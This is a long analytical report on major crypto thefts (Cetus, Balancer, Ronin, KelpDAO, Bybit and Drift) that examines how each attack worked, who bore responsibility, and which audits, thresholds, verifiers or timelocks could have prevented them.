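After the Cetus theft, a BlockSec executive called audits "inherently imperfect" and noted that the industry had spent $1 billion on them in 2023 but still lost $2 billion to theft, according to Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security*. These figures don't show that audits fail, because nobody knows how much thieves would have taken without them, and some of the losses came from thefts that no code audit could have stopped. Brener and colleagues reply that OpenZeppelin alone has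 found more than 700 critical or high-severity flaws before release. That is good evidence that audits find real bugs, though it comes from a firm that sells audits and doesn't show how many of the bugs a thief would have found.

### Years of use without a theft

The faulty check had been live on Sui for about two years before the Cetus theft, and Balancer's first vulnerable pools dated from 2021. Those years of ordinary use had not tested how the contracts handled extreme inputs. Nobody has an honest reason to request 10^34 units of liquidity in a price range far from the market, or to trade 17 billionths of a billionth of an ether. The thieves chose those inputs because the contracts handled them badly.

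A clean record also depends on what thieves are looking for. Trail of Bits says that in 2021 the industry did not consider rounding a significant risk, and that the biggest thefts came from stolen keys and faulty permissions. In 2023 a rounding error cost Hundred Finance, a lending service, all its funds, and thieves used the same flaw against several other services, including Sonne Finance. More people now knew to look for this kind of error, though Balancer's code had not become any less safe. Trail of Bits has since tightened its ratings. It rated the arithmetic of Balancer's linear pools "Moderate" in 2021, but would now rate code without a thorough rounding strategy "Weak". An old audit can therefore become misleading even if nobody changes the code.

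### The cheapest changes

The easiest way to prevent the Cetus theft would have been a single test confirming that the overflow check rejected 2^192. Competent teams normally test a safety check at its limit, so by the standard applied to Nomad, Cetus's release procedure also failed. The case against Balancer's procedure is weaker. Correcting the rounding would have taken a very small code change, but discovering the need for it required combining an almost empty pool, unsettled debts and dozens of swaps. Trail of Bits' 2021 warning gave the developers a reason to investigate, but the firm could not determine whether the problem was serious.

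Operational measures could still limit the losses once the thefts had begun, and they had very different results in the two cases.

### Sui's validators freeze the stolen money

Cetus disabled its main pools within 30 minutes, but the thief had already taken about $223 million. Sui's validators, the computers that approve transactions on the network, saved most of the money. Within an hour and twenty minutes of the attack, they began voting to reject transactions from the thief's addresses. The weight of each validator's vote depends on how much SUI its operator and supporters have staked, and a transaction needs approval from more than two thirds of the stake. Once validators with over a third of the stake were rejecting the thief's transactions, the thief could not move the remaining money.

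The freeze covered about $162 million, or 73 percent of the loss. The thief had already moved about $60 million across a bridge to Ethereum, where the validators could not freeze it, and exchanged it for ether.

Critics objected that the freeze exposed central control. People use a blockchain partly because no company or official can block their payments, but Sui's validators had shown that they could block anyone's. Validators under pressure from a government could use the same method against a lawful user.

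Cetus replied by proposing that validators and holders of staked SUI vote on whether to return the frozen money to its owners. Returning it required a change to the network's software. "No one can make this decision unilaterally," Cetus wrote, and it promised to respect the result. The proposal passed with 90.9 percent support, according to Yellow's *Biggest Crypto Exploits Of 2025–2026*. Yellow describes this as a vote to approve the freeze, but according to The Block's timeline, the freeze happened before Cetus proposed the vote.

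The reply addresses only half of the objection. The vote gave the network's large holders a say in what happened to the money, but the validators had already frozen it without asking them. The critics were right about how much power the validators have, though without that power Cetus's depositors would probably have lost most of the $162 million for good. Cetus reopened after 17 days, using the recovered funds, $7 million of its own reserves and a $30 million loan from the Sui Foundation.

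### Why Balancer could pause only some pools

Balancer had faced the same choice between stopping thieves and limiting its own power, and for years it had chosen to limit its power. Its older pools had a pause switch that worked for only six months after Balancer released each version. After that, nobody could stop trading, so users did not have to trust Balancer to leave the pools alone. After another theft in 2023, Balancer released version 6 of its composable stable pools with a pause switch that worked for four years. But it could not extend the period for the version 5 pools, where many users had left their money.

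Both versions contained the same error on 3 November, so their outcomes can be compared almost directly. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that the emergency system run by Hypernative, a monitoring company, was triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that a minute later Balancer had paused every version 6 pool it could. AMBCrypto puts the money this protected at $19.3 million. The version 5 pools stayed open to the thief, and BlockSec notes that copycats joined in. A longer pause window would not have prevented the theft, since the thief took a large amount before anyone could respond, but it would have stopped the later attacks.

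Other people recovered some of the stolen tokens. StakeWise, which issues a token representing staked ether, used its multisignature wallet to take back about $19 million of that token and $1.9 million of another within 90 minutes. Balancer had promised friendly hackers 10 percent of anything they rescued, and some got their transactions in before the thief's. *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2*, a proposal by Xeonus and 0xDanko on Balancer's forum, lists about $3.9 million from outside rescuers. Balancer and Certora moved another $4.1 million out of vulnerable pools that nobody had yet attacked.

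AMBCrypto subtracts $45.7 million "protected or recovered" from the $121.1 million stolen, leaving $75.4 million with the attackers. This probably understates what they kept, because the $45.7 million includes the $19.3 million in paused pools, which they never took. Without it, the recovery comes to about $26 million.

Attempts to freeze the rest had mixed success. On Sonic, a smaller network where a copy of Balancer's code lost about $3 million, the operators set the thief's balance of the network's own coin to zero so the thief could not pay transaction fees. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026) explain that this failed because the stolen token accepted a signed permission in place of a transaction. The thief used one to authorize a second address to move the tokens, then sold them from there.

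Balancer Labs, the company behind the exchange, announced in March 2026 that it was closing (The Block, *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit*, 2026). Its co-founder Fernando Martinelli said the exchange itself would continue with a smaller organization.

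## Ronin, 2022, and KelpDAO, 2026: bridges with too few independent approvers

Ronin's bridge required five signatures to release funds, and KelpDAO's required one. In both cases, thieves supplied valid signatures and the bridges' contracts worked as designed. Ronin lost about $620 million in March 2022, and KelpDAO lost about $292 million in April 2026. Both thefts were operational failures, because the thieves could get every required approval by breaking into a single company.

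### How one break-in produced five signatures

Ronin is a blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity, and the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran much of it. Any five of Ronin's nine validators could approve a withdrawal from the bridge between Ronin and Ethereum. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the first public notice of the theft, says Sky Mavis chose five because some validators were failing to keep up with the chain. A higher threshold would have left more withdrawals stuck.

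Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators, so a thief who took over its systems would have been one signature short. The fifth came from Axie DAO, a separate organization linked to the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis, struggling with heavy traffic, asked Axie DAO to help it offer players free transactions. Axie DAO put Sky Mavis on a list that allowed it to sign transactions on Axie DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody took Sky Mavis off the list.

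Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, says the attacker compromised one Sky Mavis employee through spear-phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular person), moved into the company's network, and reached its four validators. The attacker then used the server that handled free transactions to obtain Axie DAO's signature. Press reports described the lure as a fake job offer. Ronin's own accounts don't mention one, though it would fit the methods that the FBI, CISA and the Treasury described in their TraderTraitor advisory.

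In its first notice, Ronin said that five private keys were hacked, but it also said that the attacker got a signature from Axie DAO's validator through the server. The fifth key, Axie DAO's, may therefore never have been stolen. Guarding it more carefully would not have helped, because the validator would still have signed for anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems.

On 23 March 2022, the attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC in two transactions. Sky Mavis found out six days later, when a user complained of being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The company admitted it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. An alarm would probably have come too late to stop the theft, since two transactions emptied the bridge, but it might have given the issuer of USDC time to freeze the stolen USDC. Most of the stolen money was still in the thief's wallet when Sky Mavis noticed.

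### What five out of nine is worth

Suppose that a thief has a 5 percent chance of compromising each of nine keys and that the keys are independent, so getting one doesn't help with the rest. The chance of getting at least five is

P(5 or more) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys from nine. This comes to about 0.003 percent.

If one company holds four of the keys, a single break-in, again with a 5 percent chance, yields all four. The thief then needs only one of the other five keys, and has a 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent, chance of getting at least one. Multiplying by the 5 percent chance of the break-in gives an overall chance of about 1.1 percent. If the company can also obtain a fifth signature, as Sky Mavis could, the break-in alone is enough.

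| Arrangement | Chance of a successful theft | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent keys, five needed | 0.0033% | 1 in 30,000 |
| Four keys at one company, five needed | 1.1% | 1 in 90 |
| The same company can also obtain a fifth signature, five needed | 5% | 1 in 20 |
| The same company can also obtain a fifth signature, eight needed | 0.0024% | 1 in 42,000 |

All four arrangements have nine validators, but the third is about 1,500 times as risky as the first. The 5 percent figure is invented, and real thieves don't attack keys at random. A thief who already has four keys will work hard for the fifth, so even the first row is probably too optimistic.

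Removing Sky Mavis from Axie DAO's list in December 2021 was the easiest change that would have prevented the Ronin theft. But by these figures, it would have reduced the risk only from 5 percent to 1.1 percent. A higher threshold would have reduced it far more, even with the old permission still in place, but would also have made the bridge unavailable more often. If each validator is independently offline 5 percent of the time, a bridge that needs eight of nine validators is down about 7 percent of the time, while one that needs five is almost never down.

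### What Ronin changed

Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight as soon as it discovered the theft and replaced all its validators within two days. By late April, Ronin had 11 validators, and it aimed to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. Sky Mavis also redesigned the bridge so that very large withdrawals would need a person's approval, planned to give staff work-only devices, and offered up to $1 million for reports of security flaws. The bridge passed one internal and two external audits, and Ronin expected to reopen it on 28 June. Sky Mavis promised to reimburse users, partly from a $150 million funding round led by Binance.

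Ronin's nine validators would have been enough if nine separate organizations had run them. A week after the theft, Ronin called the small number of validators the "root cause", which is only partly right. The post-mortem sets targets for the number of validators but doesn't limit how many one company may control, and adding validators helps only if other organizations run them.

### How KelpDAO's verifier came to approve a false message

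KelpDAO, usually called Kelp, is a restaking service. It takes ether that people have already staked and pledges it again to secure other services for an extra reward. In exchange, depositors receive a token called rsETH, which they can trade or use as collateral. A bridge holds rsETH on Ethereum for people who use it on other chains, and releases it when they destroy the matching tokens there.

Kelp's bridge used LayerZero, a system for sending messages between blockchains. Each application built on LayerZero chooses which verifiers must confirm its messages. Kelp's bridge required only one verifier, which the company LayerZero Labs ran.

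The verifier learned what had happened on another chain by asking nodes, servers that answer questions about a blockchain. It used two of LayerZero's own nodes and an outside provider. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), prepared with help from the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike, gives this sequence:

1. **6 March.** The attacker tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading a malicious code repository. It installed software that gave the attacker control of the developer's laptop.
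2. **30 March to 16 April.** Using session keys stolen from the laptop, the attacker explored LayerZero's cloud systems. A session key proves that a user has already logged in, so the compulsory second login step didn't help.
3. **16 to 18 April.** The attacker altered the two internal nodes while they were running. They gave false answers to the verifier and correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools.
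4. **18 April, 16:30 UTC.** The attacker flooded the outside provider with traffic until it stopped responding. The verifier then relied on the two altered nodes alone.
5. **17:35 UTC.** The verifier signed a message saying that someone had destroyed 116,500 rsETH on a blockchain called Unichain. Kelp's contract on Ethereum released the same amount to the attacker.

The malicious repository's name included the words "candidate-repo", which suggests a test for a job applicant, but LayerZero does not say how the attacker persuaded the developer to download it.

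Anyone with accurate data from both chains could easily have spotted the false message. *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), from Aave, the lending service that suffered most from the theft, notes that Unichain had sent only 307 messages along this route when Ethereum accepted number 308. The contract's balance fell from 116,723 rsETH to 223. The verifier later approved another false message, for 40,000 rsETH, but Kelp had already frozen the receiving address.

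LayerZero had several sources of information, but they weren't independent enough. The two internal nodes ran on separate clusters in different regions, which protects against a power cut, but one developer's stolen credentials opened both. The outside provider was independent, but the attacker never had to make it give false data, because LayerZero's software carried on without it when it stopped answering. If the verifier had been set to sign only after the outside provider confirmed the data, the flood of traffic would have delayed withdrawals, but the theft would have failed.

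LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, stressed the company's "least-privilege principles", meaning that staff get only the access they need. The final report casts doubt on this, because it lists as an improvement that developer credentials no longer carry administrator-level access to the systems that ran the nodes.

### How the loss spread to lenders

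The attacker deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH with Aave as collateral and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all of it in ether. The rsETH was genuine, so Aave's contracts accepted it. A borrower with stolen collateral has no reason to repay, so the loan let the attacker effectively sell the tokens without pushing down their price. Aave began freezing rsETH at about 19:00 UTC, almost an hour and a half after the theft.

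The theft also left 112,204 of the rsETH tokens in circulation with nothing behind them. Aave's losses depended on how Kelp shared out this shortfall:

- If all holders shared it, each token would lose 15 percent of its value and Aave would have about $124 million in debts it could not collect.
- If only holders on the other chains bore it, their tokens would lose 74 percent and the bad debt would reach $230 million.

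Aave had let people borrow up to 95 percent of the value of their rsETH. Someone who had borrowed $95 against $100 of rsETH would leave Aave about $10 short in the first case and $69 short in the second. These losses would fall on borrowers and lenders who had nothing to do with the thief.

The theft also affected people who had never owned rsETH. By 20 April, borrowers had taken all the ether in Aave's pools on five chains, so depositors could not withdraw it. Aave's own contracts worked correctly throughout, as Aave stresses, but Aave had chosen to lend so much against a token whose backing on other chains depended on one verifier.

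Some of the money came back. Aave reported that on 21 April the security council of Arbitrum, another blockchain, froze 30,766 ether (about $71 million at the prices in Aave's report) at one of the attacker's addresses. By 9 May, a recovery fund had raised more than $300 million, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). LayerZero gave 5,000 ether and lent Aave another 5,000. A judge allowed the frozen ether to go to the recovery effort despite a competing claim from victims of North Korean terrorism.

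### Who chose the single verifier

In its first statement, LayerZero blamed Kelp, saying that LayerZero and others had told Kelp about the benefits of using several verifiers and that Kelp "chose" one anyway. Kelp replied that a single verifier was the setting in LayerZero's documentation and the default for any new token of this type, and that LayerZero's team had confirmed that the defaults were appropriate. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, dates this reply to 20 April and reports Kelp's claim that LayerZero never specifically recommended changing the setting.

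In May, Kelp published what it said were private messages from LayerZero's staff. CoinDesk's *Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million* (2026) quotes one that begins "No problem on using defaults either" and leaves the decision to Kelp's team. CoinDesk could not authenticate it. If it is real, it shows that someone at LayerZero raised no objection, but the quoted words do not mention the number of verifiers. That makes it weaker than the "explicit" approval Kelp claimed, according to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*.

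The two companies contradict each other most directly over what the default was:

| Question | Kelp's account | LayerZero's account |
|---|---|---|
| Was one verifier the default? | Yes, in the documentation and in new deployments | No, almost all routes defaulted to several |
| How did Kelp come to have one? | It followed the defaults, with LayerZero's approval | It started with two and switched to one |
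| Did LayerZero warn Kelp? | Not specifically, in eight discussions over more than two years | Yes, it had passed on advice to use several |
| What caused the loss? | A break-in at LayerZero | At first, Kelp's setting; later, both |

Part of the dispute comes from the word "default", which can mean the setting that applies if a developer chooses nothing, or the example that a developer copies from the instructions. CoinDesk found that LayerZero's quick-start guide and official sample code listed LayerZero Labs as the only required verifier. LayerZero answered that templates with one verifier point to a dummy verifier that rejects every message until the developer chooses real ones. That seems inconsistent with sample code that names LayerZero Labs, though the two sides may mean different templates.

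LayerZero's claim that Kelp switched from two verifiers to one is more specific, and outsiders can check it because every settings change is recorded on the ledger. If the claim is correct, Kelp changed the setting itself rather than just keeping a default. According to LayerZero's report, a single key controlled the account that could change Kelp's settings, so one person could have removed the second verifier without anyone else's approval.

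Both companies' accounts of the warnings may be true. LayerZero could have recommended several verifiers to everyone, as its integration checklist did, without telling Kelp that Kelp's setting was dangerous. According to data Kelp cited, about 47 percent of 2,665 active LayerZero contracts used one verifier. This shows that general advice wasn't working, though it doesn't prove that one verifier was the default. LayerZero was well placed to notice the problem, since its own verifier was signing for many of these contracts.

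On 8 May, LayerZero (2026) admitted that it "made a mistake" by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transfers. Its final report ten days later describes both the single verifier and LayerZero's own compromised nodes as failures.

Kelp was responsible for a setting that let a single verifier approve the release of about $290 million, and LayerZero was responsible for running that verifier insecurely and agreeing to be the only one. Either company could easily have prevented the theft. Kelp could have required a second verifier that didn't rely on the same nodes. LayerZero could have refused to be anyone's only verifier, a rule it announced the day after the theft. The rule would have forced many customers to change their settings, but it would have protected all of them at once, including those who never read the advice.

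### Why the same weakness came back

No review clearly covered the use of a single verifier. Kelp had paid for audits of its contracts, but Runtime Verification, a firm that checks software, points out that the number of verifiers was a setting, which no code audit would have examined. OpenZeppelin likewise places the failure outside the contract code. The security researcher Sujith Somraaj says that LayerZero rejected a report describing the same pattern of attack, and LayerZero confirmed that its reward program for reporting flaws excluded single-verifier settings. The company's reason was that anyone could otherwise build an application, make themselves its only verifier, and claim a reward for exploiting it. That is a fair reason not to pay for such reports, but it left nobody clearly responsible for the danger.

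The number of approvers is also usually easier to see than what they share. Anyone could count Ronin's nine validators, but only someone who knew about a temporary arrangement from the previous November could tell that one company could sign for five of them. Kelp similarly alleges that many of the same addresses had administrator rights over both LayerZero Labs' verifier and one run by another company, Nethermind. CoinDesk did not verify this, and LayerZero says that such administrators can delay messages but cannot forge them. If so, the overlap would not have let one company approve a theft on the other's behalf. It would be more serious if two verifiers got their information from the same nodes, because one false answer could mislead both.

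Both companies had also chosen to keep their services running when something went wrong. Sky Mavis set a low approval threshold because validators lagged, and it borrowed Axie DAO's signature to cope with heavy traffic. LayerZero let its verifier continue when a data source went offline. Companies are under steady pressure to put uptime ahead of safeguards, because users notice a stuck withdrawal immediately, while a missing safeguard causes no trouble until someone attacks.

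LayerZero had designed its system to avoid the weakness of older bridges, where one set of approvers protected everyone's money. It let each application control its own security, and many chose a single approver. LayerZero's first statement credited this design with confining the damage to Kelp. That seems too generous, since the altered nodes could presumably have deceived the verifier about any other application that relied on it alone for messages from Unichain. The attacker may have targeted only Kelp because it offered the largest sum.

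LayerZero's verifier now signs only when several independent sources agree, and the company is raising its defaults to five verifiers where possible and at least three elsewhere. Kelp is moving rsETH to Chainlink's competing system. But as of 5 May, LayerZero's documentation still listed LayerZero Labs as the only available verifier on at least two chains, so developers there could not follow the advice to use a second one.

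## Bybit, 2025, and Drift, 2026: thefts from systems that required several signers

At Ronin, one company could produce enough signatures to empty the bridge. Bybit and Drift had divided their keys among several people, and the thieves do not appear to have stolen any of the keys. Instead, they tricked the signers into approving transactions whose effects the signers misunderstood. Bybit, one of the largest exchanges, lost about $1.5 billion this way in February 2025. Drift, an exchange on Solana, lost about $285 million in about 12 minutes on 1 April 2026.

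### From a supplier's laptop to Bybit's signers

Bybit kept a large amount of ether in a multisignature cold wallet that ran on software from a supplier called Safe. Three of the six keyholders had to approve each transaction. They reviewed it on Safe's website, then signed it with Ledger hardware devices.

The attacker began with a developer who was one of very few people at Safe with elevated access, according to findings by Safe and the security firm Mandiant reported in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). On 4 February, the developer downloaded a software project whose name suggested a stock-investment simulator, and the attacker gained control of the developer's Mac. The attacker then took session tokens for Safe's Amazon cloud account, which bypassed the second login step, as stolen session keys did at LayerZero a year later. Wilson Center's *The Bybit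 Heist* adds that the attacker worked during the developer's normal hours and so avoided notice.

The attackers then replaced a script on Safe's website. Richardson (2025), writing for the news site The Daily Hodl, quotes investigators who dated the change to 15:29 UTC on 19 February. According to BlockSec, the new script interfered only with Bybit's transactions, so Safe's other customers had no problems to report.

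Two days later, Bybit's staff opened the site to make an internal transfer, which NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* describes as apparently routine. The page displayed that transfer, but the script sent a different transaction to the signers' devices, and three people signed it. According to the timeline in Netlas' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack & How OSINT Led to Its Attribution*, the transaction went through at 14:13:35 UTC. The attacker put the clean script back at 14:15:13 and took about 400,000 ether at 14:16:11. Curvegrid (2025) counts 13 Ethereum blocks, or about two and a half minutes, between the approval and the end of the theft.

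A Safe wallet is a proxy, meaning that it runs code stored in a separate contract. The transaction that the signers approved replaced that contract's address with the address of one the attacker had written. The attacker could move the money in later transactions without Bybit's signatures.

### Why the hardware devices did not reveal the switch

The Ledger devices received the real transaction rather than the false one on the page, so in principle the signers had evidence of the deception, but in a form that was hard to read. A hardware device can display a simple payment as an amount and an address, but it receives a change to a wallet contract as encoded data. If it can't decode the data, it shows the raw data or only a hash, which identifies the transaction exactly but doesn't show what it does. Signers who see unreadable strings every time they approve a transaction will not be alarmed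 when a malicious transaction looks the same.

An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. That seems right, but checking the device more carefully would not have helped much, because the signers had nothing to compare its display with. A signer could have entered the details of the intended transfer on a separate computer, calculated the hash, and compared it with the one on the device. The hashes would not have matched, because the transactions were different.

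This check works only if the signer takes the details from Bybit's own payment request. A tool that fetched the pending transaction from Safe's servers might have fetched the attacker's version. The hashes would then have matched, making the signer more confident in a fraudulent transaction.

Bybit had some warning of this kind of attack. In October 2024, thieves took $50 million from Radiant, a lending service. As The Block recounts, the developers' infected laptops displayed a familiar Safe page while their hardware devices signed malicious transactions. In December, two months before Bybit's loss, Radiant's team attributed the theft to a North Korean hacker. Attackers had also attacked crypto software through suppliers' code before; Khan (2025), in *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*, lists several cases, though most cost a few million dollars or less.

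### What each investigation established

Bybit hired two firms, Sygnia and Verichains, whose interim findings came out five days after the theft. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that Sygnia found the malicious script in a Chrome browser's stored files and checked it against archived copies of Safe's website. This is strong evidence, because neither Bybit nor Safe controls a public web archive. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* quotes Sygnia's conclusion that the code originated in "Safe Wallet's infrastructure". Sygnia had found no break-in at Bybit "thus far". According to Khan, Verichains concluded that the attacker had used a compromised Safe credential to replace the files.

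Both firms worked for Bybit, but the attack began inside Safe. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) attributes the finding about the developer's machine to Sygnia, but the best evidence for it is Safe's admission, since Safe had a strong reason to deny it. The date of the infection and the finding that session tokens were stolen come from Safe's later work with Mandiant.

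The FBI notice covers only who carried out the theft, not how the attackers got in or what the signers saw. Mandiant, which examined the evidence in its investigation for Safe, also named TraderTraitor, and this gives the attribution some support. But the FBI had already published its conclusion, so the two attributions may not be fully independent.

### How Bybit and Safe described responsibility

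Six days after losing $1.5 billion, Bybit (2025) issued a press release headed "No Compromise in Infrastructure", in which it described itself as "100% secure". It blamed the theft on stolen credentials belonging to a Safe developer, which had allowed the attacker to "totally deceive signers". Bybit proposed looking for other wallet suppliers, but the release did not mention how its signers checked transactions.

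In the Safe Ecosystem Foundation's published admission, Safe's wallet team stressed that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or source code. The team called the difficulty of verifying transactions "an ecosystem-wide challenge".

Both statements are probably accurate but incomplete. The attacker did not need to enter Bybit's network, but Bybit's approval process depended on a web page that Bybit did not control. Safe's source code may have been clean, but customers used the copy on its website, which an attacker could alter with one developer's credentials. Describing verification as everyone's problem also draws attention away from Safe's altered script.

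Either Bybit or Safe could have stopped the theft with little effort. Bybit's signers could have compared hashes, which would have taken minutes for a transfer from a cold wallet. Safe could have run a program to compare the live website with the version its developers had released. The altered script was on the site for almost 47 hours, so even a daily comparison would probably have caught it. Khan reports that on 26 February Safe added attestation, a signed record of where files came from, to its releases. This helps only if someone checks the live files against the record.

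### How the attacker gained control of Drift

Drift let people trade with borrowed money and borrow against many kinds of token. A five-member Security Council controlled its settings, including which tokens counted as collateral and how much money could leave. Any two members could approve a change, and it took effect immediately because the timelock was set to zero.

In a preliminary account dated 5 April, Drift (2026) describes a deception that lasted about six months. In autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm met Drift's contributors at a conference. They kept meeting them at conferences in several countries, discussed trading strategies with them on Telegram, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money with Drift. Drift suspects that one contributor copied a code repository the group had shared and that another installed a test version of the group's supposed wallet app.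 Opening the repository may have been enough to infect a machine, because of a known weakness in two popular code editors.

The account doesn't explain what the signers saw when they approved the transactions. Drift first said that they had most likely approved them because of targeted deception or disguised transaction data, as relayed by wublock in *Drift Loses $285 Million*. Drift also said that all the signers used cold wallets, according to CoinGape's *Drift Hack Update*. If so, the keys were probably offline, and the attacker needed the signers to approve the transactions on their devices.

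The attacker also had to keep the approvals from expiring. A normal Solana transaction lapses about a minute after signing. Solana also offers durable nonces, a feature for people who sign offline and submit later. A durable nonce replaces the usual expiry with a stored number, and the signature stays valid until someone updates that number. The attacker could therefore collect approvals one at a time and use them together. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) and c4lvin (2026), in *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*, reconstruct most of the sequence from the ledger:

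| Date, 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The attacker withdrew 10 ether from a mixing service and used it to create a worthless token, CVT |
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts appeared, two of them linked to council members |
| 27 March | Drift changed the council's membership, which cancelled the approvals collected so far |
| 30 March | A new durable nonce account appeared, linked to a member of the new council |
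| 1 April, about 16:05 | Drift made a test withdrawal; a minute later the attacker submitted two approved transactions |
| 1 April, over about 12 minutes | The attacker made 31 withdrawals |
| 1 April, about 18:10 | Drift warned users to stop making deposits |
| 1 April, 18:31 | Drift paused the exchange |

The attacker lost the first set of approvals when the council changed, but replaced them within three days. Hypernative notes that four of the five members were new. They were presumably expecting administrative requests and had little experience of what a normal one looked like. Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit* says the change also removed an earlier delay, which may have helped the attacker further. It gives the delay as "typically 24 to 72" hours, which leaves Drift's own previous setting unclear.

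### How control became withdrawals

The first of the two transactions created a proposal to make the attacker Drift's administrator and recorded one approval. The second, moments later, added the other approval and carried out the proposal. The attacker then had to turn the power to change settings into money, and did so by borrowing against CVT. Leaving aside some adjustments, the amount someone could borrow was roughly

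borrowing limit = number of tokens × price × collateral weight

The weight is the share of a token's value that the exchange counts as collateral. An administrator could choose both the weight and the source of the token's price. The attacker, who had created about 750 million CVT, used one transaction to list CVT as collateral, assign it a price feed they controlled, and raise the weight to the maximum. With a price of $1 and a weight of 1, a deposit of 500 million CVT would have supported loans of $500 million. According to c4lvin, Drift held only about $309 million, and the market where CVT actually traded contained about $500.

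Drift also limited unusually large withdrawals, which should have contained the loss, but the same transaction raised the limits on five markets so high that they had no effect. Because the administrator could change the limits, they could not contain a theft by someone who had taken over that role.

Three audit firms had reviewed Drift's code between 2022 and 2024. c4lvin points out that the code worked as they had verified, because it was supposed to obey the administrator. The thief needed other people's approvals, so the theft counts as an operational failure. But c4lvin also faults the design for letting one transaction remove several defences. Better code could have limited the damage by refusing to give any new token a high weight, even at the administrator's request.

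Drift's early accounts emphasized the attacker's skill. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), the company called the attack "novel". Its 5 April account focused on the false trading firm and did not mention the two-signature threshold or the missing timelock. Drift's plans for reopening were more revealing because they included adding timelocks and removing durable nonces.

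### Little of Drift's money came back

Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) put the final loss at $295.4 million, about $10 million above early estimates. The thieves had converted most of the stolen funds to 130,259 ether in four wallets, where investigators could see it but Drift could not recover it. Circle, which issues USDC, had frozen $3.36 million. Wormhole, which by then delayed some transfers, was holding bitcoin and ether tokens worth about $5.3 million at the prices in Drift's loss figures. The amounts held by Wormhole and frozen by Circle were together about 3 percent of the total loss.

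A faster freeze might have saved more of the money. c4lvin reports that the attacker moved large amounts of USDC to Ethereum through Circle's own transfer system, and that Circle did not block this route in the first few hours. Critics who had long objected to Circle's power to freeze money then blamed it for being slow to do so.

Drift planned to give users tokens representing their losses and to repay those losses from future revenue and outside support. The exchange has since changed its name to Velocity DEX, according to The Defiant's *Drift Protocol Rebrands to Velocity DEX Ahead of Relaunch*. In June, Drift (2026) reported that Mandiant had attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls UNC6862. Drift had earlier suspected a different North Korean group, the one behind the Radiant theft.

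### When several approvals amount to one

In both thefts, a second signature added little information because the second signer had no separate way to know what the transaction did. Bybit's signers all relied on the same web page. Drift's signers may each have seen something different, but the attacker was manipulating them within one organization, during a change that made strange requests seem normal.

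Suppose a signer who checks a fraudulent transaction independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing the fraud. If three signers each check it independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If all three rely on the same false page, that chance is close to zero, however careful they are.

Even independent checks can fail if a signer who has doubts only refuses to sign. If any three of six keyholders can approve a transaction, a thief turned down by one can ask another. By the same invented figures, the thief would fool at least three of the six about 93 percent of the time. Someone who notices a problem therefore needs to be able to stop the transaction, or at least warn everyone else.

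Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* recommends validating each transaction through several independent channels. At Bybit, the separate hash calculation would have counted as an independent channel, as would a phone call between signers to agree on the hash, if at least one of them had calculated it from the original request. Buying more Ledger devices or opening Safe's website on a different laptop would not have counted.

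Drift's second signer could also have checked the ledger for the proposal they were approving. The first transaction created that proposal on 1 April, after both signers had signed, so a search from a clean computer would have found nothing. A rule against approving unpublished proposals could therefore have exposed the fraud. Banning durable nonces would also have helped, because the attacker would have had to submit the first approval within about a minute, leaving the proposal in public view while they tried to get the second signature.

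Drift's relaunch plan requires signers to use dedicated devices and to verify each transaction "outside the primary signing interface". The second requirement is more important. A dedicated device is harder to infect through a shared repository, but it does not protect a signer who believes a false explanation of the transaction's purpose.

### What a 24-hour delay would have changed

At Drift, a 24-hour timelock would have given the company a good chance of stopping the theft. The proposal to replace the administrator would have been on the public ledger until about 16:05 on 2 April, while the money was still in place. Drift warned the public about two hours after the attack began, which is slow but well within 24 hours. Someone would still have had to notice the proposal and have the power to cancel it. c4lvin recommends a delay of at least 48 hours and automatic alerts. Setting any substantial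 delay was also the least burdensome change available, since it would have had few drawbacks beyond slower administration.

Whether a delay would have helped Bybit depends on what it covered. If the wallet had delayed only changes to its own rules, the staff would have expected their transfer to arrive within minutes. When it didn't, they would have known something was wrong and had a day to find the cause. If the wallet had delayed every transaction, they would have expected to wait, and nothing would have seemed wrong until the money was gone. They could still have discovered the change by reading the pending transaction from the ledger, but Safe's page might have kept showing the false one.

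To use a delay, Bybit would also have needed a way to cancel the change, or move the money first, without relying on Safe's website, which the attacker had compromised. The wallet contract itself would have had to enforce the delay, because the attacker could have altered any countdown on the website.

### The case against long delays

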